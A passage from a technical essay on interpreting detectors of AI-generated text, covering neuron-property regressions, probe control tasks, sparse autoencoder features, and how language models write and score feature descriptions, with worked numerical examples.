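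When the properties do correlate with each other, the total can be higher or lower. For two properties that correlate r₁ and r₂ with the neuron and r₁₂ with each other, the share explained is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

If a neuron's activation has a correlation of r₁ = 0.5 with one property and r₂ = 0.4 with another, the share of its variance that the two explain together depends on the correlation between them, r₁₂. If r₁₂ is 0.6, the properties largely overlap and together explain 27%, barely more than the 25% that the first explains alone. They explain 41% if r₁₂ is 0 and 58% if it is −0.3. Most of the variance is probably unexplained, since the other correlations are likely to be weaker than the strongest ones, but only a joint regression would confirm this.

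Total variance may also be the wrong thing to explain, because most of a neuron's variation usually lies within the two groups, while the detector uses the difference between them. For example, a neuron's activation might have a standard deviation of 2 and average 1.2 points higher in machine texts. It might also rise by 2 points for each additional letter in the mean word length, which has a standard deviation of 0.4 letters and is half a letter higher in machine texts. Word length would then account for only 16% of the neuron's variance but for 1.0 of the 1.2 points that separate the groups. "Long words" would therefore explain well why the neuron helps the detector, even though it would describe the neuron's overall activity poorly.

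### Do the signs disagree?

No neuron in Blicharz and Grunwald's table changes sign between generators. Neuron 308 in layer 12 has a positive correlation for both GPT-4 and LLaMA, and neuron 531 in layer 5 has a negative one for both Mistral and Cohere. The table mixes positive and negative correlations because it includes different neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald instead interpret the mix as a neuron rising with word length under one generator and falling under another, and see it as evidence against a general response to lexical complexity.

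Two neurons that respond to word length in opposite directions can still push the verdict in the same direction. If the probe gives neuron 308 a positive weight and neuron 531 a negative one, longer words push the score towards "AI" through both. Blicharz and Grunwald rank the neurons by the size of their weights but don't report the signs, so this remains possible.

One could easily check whether long words consistently favour the same verdict by measuring both neurons on all six datasets and multiplying each correlation by the sign of the neuron's weight. BERT is frozen, so a given text produces the same activations whichever generator's dataset it appears in. If one neuron's correlation did change sign between datasets, the likely reason would be the mix of texts, since the neuron itself would be the same.

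### A stronger comparison

Four properties cover very little of what might distinguish two texts. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, measured 284 properties in eleven categories, including 58 properties of word forms, 47 of grammatical dependencies, 36 related to emotion and 19 concerning named people, places and organisations. An older set, described in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who reduced 67 grammatical features to six dimensions. One dimension contrasts formal texts, which use many nouns, with spontaneous ones, which use many pronouns and verbs. A neuron that tracked this dimension could easily look like a word-length neuron if word length were the only related property tested.

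The comparison should also include text length. Longer texts repeat common words more often, which lowers their type-token ratio, so the MPT neuron might be responding to length. One remedy is to average the type-token ratio over windows of a fixed number of words. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) includes this average among its measures, but relates them to how well whole detectors generalise, not to their neurons.

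With the properties measured, a regression can include the label and the genre directly:

activation = a + b₁ × word length + b₂ × type-token ratio + … + c × machine + genre terms + error.

Here b₁ is the change in activation for each additional letter of mean word length among texts of the same class and genre that are equal in the other properties. The coefficient c is the gap in activation between human and machine texts that the properties don't account for. If adding word length to the equation reduces c from a large value to nearly zero, word length accounts for most of the neuron's usefulness to the detector. In the example above, c would fall from 1.2 to 0.2.

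A regression with 284 properties can fit chance patterns in the training texts, so one has to test it on new texts, preferably from genres and generators not used to fit it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises studies that select features within one type of text and report good results on that same type without testing whether the features transfer. El Attar and colleagues tested transfer with a classifier that used only linguistic properties. It averaged 0.90 on genres included in its training and 0.80 on genres left out. Lexical richness, which the type-token ratio is meant to capture, was the only category of properties whose removal consistently hurt performance on unseen families of generators.

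Those scores concern the link between properties and authorship, which evidently changes with genre, so unseen genres are also useful for testing neurons. When the link between word length and authorship changes, a neuron's correlation with word length should change too if it comes from the label, but should be more stable if the neuron responds to word length itself.

### Probes and their controls

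So far we have used properties of the text to predict one neuron's activation. A probe instead predicts a property from many neurons, so it can find information that no single neuron carries. Its accuracy needs a baseline, because a flexible probe may learn the answers instead of reading them from the hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task for probes that predict properties of words, such as part of speech. They give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

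The method assumes that the hidden states can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because a probe scored 74% on the random task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task, even though other tests indicated that the probe learned little by itself. A hidden state that identifies a word also determines the random label attached to it, so a probe can succeed on the random task without memorising anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This measure reflects how hard the task is to learn as well as how accurate the probe becomes.

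For whole texts, memorisation is less of a concern than the label and genre. A linear probe with 9,216 inputs and 6,000 training texts can fit almost any set of answers, but memorised answers don't improve its accuracy on new texts. Detecting whether a human or a machine wrote the text can improve it. In the invented dataset from the first section, where long words occur in 80% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, a probe that detected only authorship would still predict whether a text contains long words with 80% accuracy.

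A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a solution. The paper's probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. To test whether the probes had learned more than position, the experimenters shuffled the outcomes among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes' AUCs were higher by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

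The equivalent for a detector would be to shuffle the word-length values among texts of the same class and genre. In the invented dataset, a probe trained on the shuffled values could still reach 80%. If the real probe reached 85%, only the five-point difference would be evidence of information about word length beyond authorship.

### What others have read from detectors

Few studies have compared the internal states of detectors with linguistic properties of the text. In *Exploring the interpretability of AI-generated response detection with probing*, Choi and Zu (2025) probed fine-tuned detectors and, according to Blicharz and Grunwald's summary, found that the detectors relied on narrow lexical or structural cues. This is consistent with word length playing a partial role, but the finding may not apply to frozen BERT.

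*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector's output with the amount of AI editing in a text. Quaremba and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states of the language model Llama-3-8B, using only the labels "human" and "machine", and applied them to human texts that AI had edited to different degrees. More heavily edited texts scored closer to "machine". The correlation was strong when they averaged separate probes for each layer and moderate when a single probe read all layers together, as in the BERT study. This result gives more detail than a difference between two groups, but editing can change vocabulary, sentence length and tone at once, and Quaremba and colleagues didn't test which of these changed the score.

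Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, removed linguistic information from RoBERTa's hidden states and measured how well a detector then worked. The detector was a logistic regression trained on the hidden states averaged over each text. To find the directions to remove, they used a separate set of sentences labelled for properties such as sentence length, the depth of the grammatical tree and the tense of the main verb. The removal method shifts the states so that their average is the same for every value of the property, so a linear classifier cannot predict the property better than by always giving the same answer.

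That collection has no human or machine labels, so the method can't produce a direction for authorship in place of one for sentence length. Removing some of the properties improved detectors' performance on unseen genres and generators, which suggests that the original detectors had relied on those properties in ways that didn't transfer.

Correlation is also a problem for removal. Long sentences tend to have deep grammatical trees, so erasing one property may erase part of the other. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) raises a similar concern that using this method to remove unwanted information, such as a document's language, from summaries of whole documents may also remove information that other tasks need. Harding's second condition therefore applies here too, and probes for tree depth would be the first to check.

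## Replacing neurons with learned features

Comparing neurons with text properties works best if each neuron responds mainly to one property. Neuron B in the earlier example responds to three. It rises equally with long words and bulleted lists and falls twice as much with quoted speech. If the three properties vary independently and by equal amounts, long words account for a sixth of B's variance, a correlation of 0.41. The best GPT-4 neuron in BERT had the same correlation with word length, though that doesn't show it is a mixture too. A better measure of word length wouldn't raise B's correlation, because the rest of its variance comes from lists and quoted speech.

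A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called features, from the hidden states. Researchers try to describe these features instead of the neurons.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on hidden states from a finished language model. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a longer list f of feature activations, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

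f = σ(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × f + b_dec

In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the feature's activation determines how much of that direction the decoder adds. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. Some SAEs instead keep only the K largest activations or learn a threshold for each feature. Training uses no labels, so nobody has to list the properties in advance or mark which texts are machine-written.

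Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the example: (0.87, 0.5) for long words, (−0.87, 0.5) for lists and (0, −1) for quoted speech. Its encoder multiplies the hidden state by each direction, and b_enc and b_dec are zero. For a token whose neurons are A = 1.74 and B = 1, the encoder's products are about 2, −1 and −1, which σ turns into (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2 × (0.87, 0.5) = (1.74, 1), the original state. B's value of 1 could have come from long words or lists, but only the long-word feature is active.

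The penalty is necessary because the three directions add up to zero, so the activations (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) rebuild the same state and have the same reconstruction error. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so training favors the second, which has only one active feature.

### From selected neurons to features

If we had such a dictionary of features for BERT, we could rewrite the selected neurons' part of the detector's score in terms of features. The starting point is a formula in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which expresses an SAE's output as a constant plus the sum of each feature's activation times its direction. For a single neuron i, that means

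value of neuron i = bᵢ + f₁ × Dᵢ₁ + f₂ × Dᵢ₂ + … + errorᵢ,

where Dᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to neuron i. Let vᵢ be the probe's weight on neuron i divided by the neuron's standard deviation, since the probe reads rescaled values. Multiplying each selected neuron by its vᵢ, adding them up and collecting the terms for each feature gives

selected neurons' part of the logit = constant + Σⱼ cⱼ × fⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢ × errorᵢ, with cⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ × Dᵢⱼ.

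The coefficient cⱼ is how far one unit of feature j moves the score through the selected neurons. In the example, let v be 0.5 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B:

- Long words: 0.5 × 0.87 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.935
- Lists: 0.5 × (−0.87) + 1 × 0.5 = 0.065
- Quoted speech: 0.5 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1

A token with long words at strength 2 and quoted speech at strength 0.5 has A = 1.74 and B = 0.5. The neurons contribute 0.5 × 1.74 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.37, and the features contribute the same amount, 2 × 0.935 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.37. The features also show that lists hardly affect the verdict, because neuron A cancels nearly all of their effect through neuron B. We could easily miss this by looking at the neurons, because B has the larger weight and rises with lists, which makes lists look like a reason for an "AI" verdict.

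This calculation used the true strengths, which the SAE has to estimate. For the same token, its encoder gives 1.76 for long words and zero for the other two features, since the long words and the quotation push neuron B in opposite directions. The features contribute 1.65 and the error term −0.28. The total is still 1.37, but quoted speech is no longer listed as a reason, and its effect is now part of the error term. This example exaggerates the problem because directions can overlap much less in a space with hundreds of coordinates, but real dictionaries leave errors too.

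The same algebra would apply to patching. The change in the logit is the sum of cⱼ × (donor's fⱼ − target's fⱼ), plus the difference in the error terms. For the Cohere news article described earlier, we could divide the shift of 5.6 among features instead of 62 neurons.

All of this is a derivation, not a published result about these neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald did not train an SAE, and they describe work with SAEs as complementary to theirs. Applying the derivation would require a dictionary for every layer of the same BERT model that contains selected neurons. Layer 12 contains 30 to 36% of the stable neurons for GPT-4, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere, but only 2 of the 52 for MPT, so a dictionary for that layer alone would explain little of the MPT detector.

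The dictionary would also have to suit the CLS vector. An SAE trained on ordinary tokens may reconstruct it badly, because the CLS token doesn't stand for any word. Training on CLS vectors alone takes a lot of compute, since each run of BERT produces only one per layer. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, trained some of their SAEs on a billion tokens, and collecting as many CLS vectors would mean running BERT on a billion passages.

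Finally, the SAE's reconstruction error has to be small in the direction that the probe uses. An SAE could reproduce 90% of the variance in BERT's hidden states and still lose most of what separates human from machine texts, if that lay in the other 10%. One can check this by giving the probe the reconstructed states and comparing its logits with the original ones. It would also make sense to compute each coefficient over all 9,216 neurons, because a feature's direction can spread over hundreds of coordinates, and its effect through 60 of them might have the opposite sign to its effect on the whole score.

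### Detectors built from features

So far, detection research has used SAEs differently, to train new classifiers on their features. Dugan and colleagues credit Scher with an early trial in 2024, using features from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. A simple classifier trained on these features detected machine text better than one trained on conventional measures of style.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, gemma-2-2b, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on general text. For every even-numbered layer, they added up each feature's activations over all the tokens in a text. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on these totals for the COLING training texts. The features gave better results than the model's original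 activations on the development texts and both test sets from other sources. Layer 16 generalised best, and its features outperformed the best earlier detector for this dataset.

The features may work better because they undo superposition, as Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest, but the comparison also favors them in two ways. First, a decision tree splits on one number at a time, so it is less suited than a linear classifier to a property that lies along a direction across many coordinates. Second, the researchers summed the features over the tokens but averaged the original activations. A sum, unlike an average, grows with the length of the text, so length was easily available only to the feature classifier.

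Neither study examined a network that someone had trained to detect machine text. Dugan and colleagues did, and compared three sets of features:

- **Base SAE:** the Gemma Scope SAEs as released, applied to the original gemma-2-2b.
- **Fine-tuned SAE:** the same SAEs after further training to reconstruct the original model's hidden states on texts from the detection dataset.
- **Detector SAE:** SAEs trained further to reconstruct the hidden states of a gemma-2-2b that Dugan and colleagues had first fine-tuned as a detector.

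In each case they used 16,384 features from each of layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. They represented each text by the highest activation that each feature reached on any token (max pooling), which gave 65,536 numbers per text. Max pooling suits properties that a single token can reveal, such as a characteristic phrase, but is less suited to averages like mean word length, because one very long word can produce the same maximum as many of them.

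The classifier was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Dugan and colleagues set the penalty so that a typical text would activate between 30 and 100 features with non-zero weights, few enough for a person to read. In a second version, they kept only features with a simulation score above 0.7, meaning that a language model could predict the feature's activity fairly well from its description alone.

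The table shows results for the COLING data. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100. The last column, which doesn't use the filter on descriptions, gives the share of machine-written texts the classifier catches when its cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags 5% of human texts.

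| Classifier | F1, development texts | F1, test texts | F1, test texts, filtered features | Machine texts caught, test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | – | 53.2% |
| Detector SAE | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 47.8% |
| Base SAE | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 81.8% |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 89.1% |
| Measured style properties | 77.9 | 72.0 | – | 33.6% |

The detector SAE performs nearly as well as the detector on the development texts, which come from sources seen in training. Both do much worse on the test texts, while the performance of the fine-tuned SAE on the original model barely changes.

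On RAID, the detector SAE had a higher F1 than the detector itself (92.5 against 89.3), but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught only 61.5% of machine texts, compared with 74.9% for the detector, so F1 makes the SAE look slightly better than it is. Dugan and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap to the detector by training XGBoost on the same features. Some of what the detector does therefore seems to depend on combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express.

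### Why the base model's features travel better

Only the SAE version built on the fine-tuned detector fails on new sources. The classifier is unlikely to be the reason, because all three versions have the same pooling, penalty and training labels. The difference must already exist in the hidden states or in the features the SAEs learned from them.

Fine-tuning can adapt the hidden states to any difference between the human and machine texts in the training data, including differences that don't occur elsewhere. A classifier trained on a frozen model may still rely on misleading features, but it can only use features the model already has.

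The SAEs' statistics fit this explanation. In the original model, about 74 features are active on an average token at layer 22, and the SAE fails to reproduce 14% of the variance. In the fine-tuned detector, only about 7 features are active, and the SAE fails to reproduce 5%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the hidden states much simpler, perhaps by removing information that didn't help on the training texts but would have helped on others. Dugan and colleagues mention the difference as a lead for further work but don't test this explanation. The comparison does show that an SAE with a smaller reconstruction error can lead to a worse detector.

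Dugan and colleagues follow a hypothesis from Quaremba and colleagues that language models learn to separate human from machine text before being trained to do so. When Quaremba and colleagues reduced the hidden states of a frozen Llama-3-8B to the two dimensions with the most variance, a straight line could largely separate human from machine text from layer 6 onwards. More flexible probes did worse than linear ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of text.

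Their linear probes also transferred well. In one experiment, they trained on texts from one of four sources (arXiv, Reddit, Yelp and news) and tested on the others. The averaged probe's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.78 to 0.91 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The probes came close to their best results with between 10 and 100 training texts. Probe weights learned from different datasets pointed in similar directions, strongly within a benchmark and moderately across benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a universal direction for machine text, since many other properties could contribute to the similarity.

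RoBERTa is much smaller than Llama-3-8B, so comparing them mixes the effects of fine-tuning and size. Dugan and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because the frozen and fine-tuned versions start from the same model. But their main comparison doesn't include a plain linear probe on the frozen gemma-2-2b, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on new texts comes from the SAE and how much from keeping the model frozen. The results with Llama suggest that a plain probe might have done well too.

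### Which detector do the features explain?

Suppose a university uses the fine-tuned detector, and it flags a student's essay. The fine-tuned SAE on the base model produces a readable list of reasons and is more reliable on unfamiliar texts, but that list explains a different classifier, which might not have flagged the essay. The university could reasonably switch to the new classifier and use the list to explain its results, but it couldn't use the list to justify the original detector's result.

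Even the detector SAE is only a partial account of the detector. Its features come from the detector's hidden states, but the logistic regression that weighs them is new. Classifiers with similar scores can also disagree on many texts. If one classifies 75% of texts correctly and another 76%, they could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 49% of them. Dugan and colleagues give evidence that their features and weights describe the new classifiers well, but connecting these to the original detector would also require comparing the verdicts text by text.

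The derivation for BERT avoids this problem because it doesn't involve training another classifier. The probe's existing weights determine each feature's coefficient, and whatever the features miss remains as an error term. For a fine-tuned network, one could similarly replace the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, run the later layers, and measure how much the detector's own logit changes.

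### Do SAEs improve on ordinary probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features help on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the candidates. They selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

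The results on shifted data matter most for detection. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, and plain logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probe. In one task, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French texts because it didn't respond to the French phrase. This is another reason to suspect that Dugan and colleagues' classifiers generalised well more because of the frozen model than because of the SAE.

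Max pooling also needs a fair comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes the highest activation over all tokens but ordinary probes only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens with a learned weighting.

One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT-3.5's. The best single SAE feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The probes read only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the machine texts and more often a space in the human ones. The SAE helped expose this flaw in the dataset. But when Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, that probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the flaw could have been found without an SAE.

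### Features that stay silent

An SAE can also split a property in ways that make its features misleading. The milder case is feature splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". These features are easy to understand, and a researcher who finds both can consider them together.

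Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature active on most tokens starting with "s", but not on "short". Another feature responded to the word "short" and also contained some of the direction for "starts with s". That component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. After Chanin and colleagues removed this component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

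The sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to keep a general feature inactive whenever a more specific one is active. Suppose "starts with s" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the token "short" contains one unit of each. Using a separate feature for each direction gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points diagonally between them reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so the SAE lowers its penalty by using that feature and leaving the "starts with s" feature inactive.

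In a detector, a "long words" feature might similarly not activate on "furthermore" because that word has its own feature. The rewritten logit would still be correct, since the "furthermore" feature's direction would include the long-word component and that feature's coefficient would reflect this. But a reader of the descriptions would conclude that the word's length played no part in the token's contribution.

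Features for things other than first letters also fail to activate where they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model examples that activate a feature and asked it to write similar ones. They then measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of new texts that also activated it. Among 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts were mostly good imitations, since human judges called 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples. Wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average, so enlarging the dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

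### Features that are active too often

Dense features, at the other extreme, are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found evidence that they are not simply a training fault. When they removed the directions of the dense features from gemma-2-2b's hidden states and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned hardly any dense features. When they removed an equal number of other features instead, the new SAE learned dense ones again.

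Some dense features track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or text, which a model needs almost everywhere. Others seem to change their meaning with the context, so no fixed description would fit them. Two opposing features at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature or the other in such pairs and had a language model judge whether the resulting text resembled the feature's earlier examples. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judgement was unclear in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from different texts.

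Dugan and colleagues' filter removes features whose descriptions predict their activity poorly, which probably includes many dense ones. This makes the remaining explanations more trustworthy but can reduce accuracy. On the test texts, the fine-tuned SAE's F1 did not fall, but the base SAE's fell from 88.9 to 80.9, so its hard-to-describe features had been helping with detection.

### No single correct dictionary

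Leask and colleagues show that the features an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary, which is a reason not to treat them as the model's real components. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one for the blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

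Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in real models by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But a smaller SAE isn't always better, because it can miss information that a larger one captures. When they inserted individual features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some of them improved the reconstruction.

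One dictionary for a detector might have separate features for a bulleted list and a bold heading, which add 0.3 and 0.4 of a logit to the score, while another has a single feature for a list under a bold heading, which adds 0.7. The total is the same, but a writer who wants to know what would have changed the verdict can use only the first to estimate that removing just the list would lower the score by 0.3. A sensible precaution is therefore to repeat the analysis with dictionaries of several sizes and rely most on reasons that appear in all of them.

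### Discovery instead of accuracy

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs often lose to simpler methods but argue that these comparisons test the wrong use. In the tasks where SAEs do badly, the researcher already knows which concept to detect or make a model express. An ordinary probe should do better there, because it reads the original hidden state, while the SAE's reconstruction leaves some information out. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. A researcher can train one on a collection of texts, select the features that best predict an outcome, and describe those features. In one study that Peng and colleagues discuss, this approach produced more useful hypotheses about which headlines attract readers than several methods without SAEs.

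This argument suits detection well, because Blicharz and Grunwald tested four properties that somebody had thought of in advance, and an SAE can suggest others. Despite their negative results, Kantamneni and colleagues also see a possible advantage in SAE probes, which separate into many features that a researcher can examine one at a time, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single direction.

Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and no longer need the activations. The labels will also show whether the feature sometimes failed to activate when the concept was present. Labels are enough to study how machine texts differ from human ones, but to learn what a particular detector responds to, researchers also need the feature's description to match its activations.

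## Writing a description and scoring it

An SAE feature comes without a name. A researcher has only its direction and a record of how active it was on each token of a large collection of texts. A person could read that record for one feature, but each version of Dugan and colleagues' classifier has 65,536 features, so researchers use language models both to write the descriptions and to check them.

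Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then received only the description and a passage, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The description "the word potential" would score well if the neuron were highly active on that word and nearly inactive on the words around it.

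OpenAI did this for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2, mostly with poor results. Just over 1,000 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI called most of those not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than human-written ones. They improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neurons responded to them.

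In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to SAEs. For each feature, they showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. They estimated that describing a million features this way costs $200. Scoring costs more, because simulation requires a prediction for every token, so they also proposed cheaper tests. In detection, a model reads the description and judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the description. Either test costs $600 to $700 per 100,000 features with Llama, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation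 and 0.59 for detection.

A description can do well on one test and badly on another. The model's description of one feature, as responding to web links that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Confirming that a marked piece of text belongs to a link is much easier than predicting which part of the link activates the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Such verbs occur almost everywhere, so the description doesn't help pick out the passages that activate the feature.

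### Describing a detector's features

Dugan and colleagues adapted fuzzing for their classifiers. Earlier studies that used SAE features for detection hadn't tested whether the features' descriptions were accurate. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the feature's highest activation in each training text. Sort the texts into bins by this number, from bin 1 (weakest) to bin 4 (strongest), and put texts that don't activate the feature in bin 0.
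2. Draw ten texts from across the bins and cut each to a snippet that extends 20 tokens either side of the most active token.
3. Mark every token on which the activation is more than 10% of the feature's highest value anywhere.
4. Show the snippets, grouped by bin, to the language model gemini-3.1-flash-lite and ask for a description of at most 20 words.
5. Give the model this description and 50 snippets in a single list, and ask it to guess which bin each came from.
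6. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the true and the guessed bins.

For one feature of a peer-review detector, the strongest snippets all had a slash marked inside a link to a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The weakest included links to other scientific publishers, and the inactive ones were ordinary review prose. The resulting description was "arxiv url path indicators".

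Suppose five snippets have true bins 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model guesses 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4. It has swapped two neighbours, so the differences in rank are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. For n items without ties, the score is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Dugan and colleagues often use 0.7 as the minimum score for a feature, but a description can reach it without helping the model judge how active the feature is. Suppose the 50 snippets are split equally among the five bins. If the model answers "0" for the inactive snippets and "4" for all the others, the score is about 0.71. If it answers "0" for the two lowest bins and "4" for the other three, the score is about 0.87.

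Both numbers seem to appear in the results. In one experiment with a detector of GPT-4o's peer reviews, 44 of 124 features scored between 0.700 and 0.707. Four of the twelve most predictive features that Dugan and colleagues list for peer reviews scored 0.866. Many descriptions probably passed because they let the model sort snippets into two groups. Paulo and colleagues would consider this good enough, because a sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of its variation comes from whether it is active at all. But a description that scores 0.87 may not be much more precise than one that scores 0.71.

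The scoring model sees the marks on the snippets, so a high score doesn't show that a person with only the description could find the right words in a full essay. Dugan and colleagues mark a random token in the inactive snippets, so the model can't just look for a mark. With only 50 snippets, chance could easily move a score from 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8. The score also depends on which model does the scoring. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a smaller version of Llama, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

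### Which texts to show

The original approach focused on the passages with the highest activations, which usually have the clearest theme. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives two examples from a classifier of news articles. One feature activated most strongly on passages about nuclear weapons and less strongly on passages about international conflict more broadly. Another activated most strongly on passages about the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on "shuttled" in an unrelated sense.

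A description based only on the top passages can therefore be too narrow. The top passages for one feature studied by Paulo and colleagues suggested that it responded to the concept of a buffer, but passages from the whole range showed that it also responded to "buff" and "Buffy". The broader description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top passages led to a clear description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Overall, sampling from the whole range was slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73.

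Using the whole range of activations also suits Dugan and colleagues' classifier better. The classifier multiplies each feature's highest activation in a text by a weight, so even a weak activation affects the verdict. A description that mentioned only buffers would mislead someone whose essay contains "Buffy".

The choice of inactive texts matters just as much. Random passages are easy to collect, and they show whether a description separates the feature's texts from ordinary writing. But most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random passage rarely resembles the texts that activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to "important" only in advice. Few random passages contain the word, so the description "the word important" would score almost as well as the correct one. Telling the two apart requires inactive passages that use "important" in other ways. Paulo and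 colleagues suggest finding these through features whose directions are similar to that of the feature under study.

For a detector, the inactive texts should also match the active ones in authorship and genre. If a feature is active mostly in machine-written reviews and the inactive texts are mostly human-written, the description "polished AI-style prose" could score well even if the feature responds to a single punctuation mark.

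### One description or several

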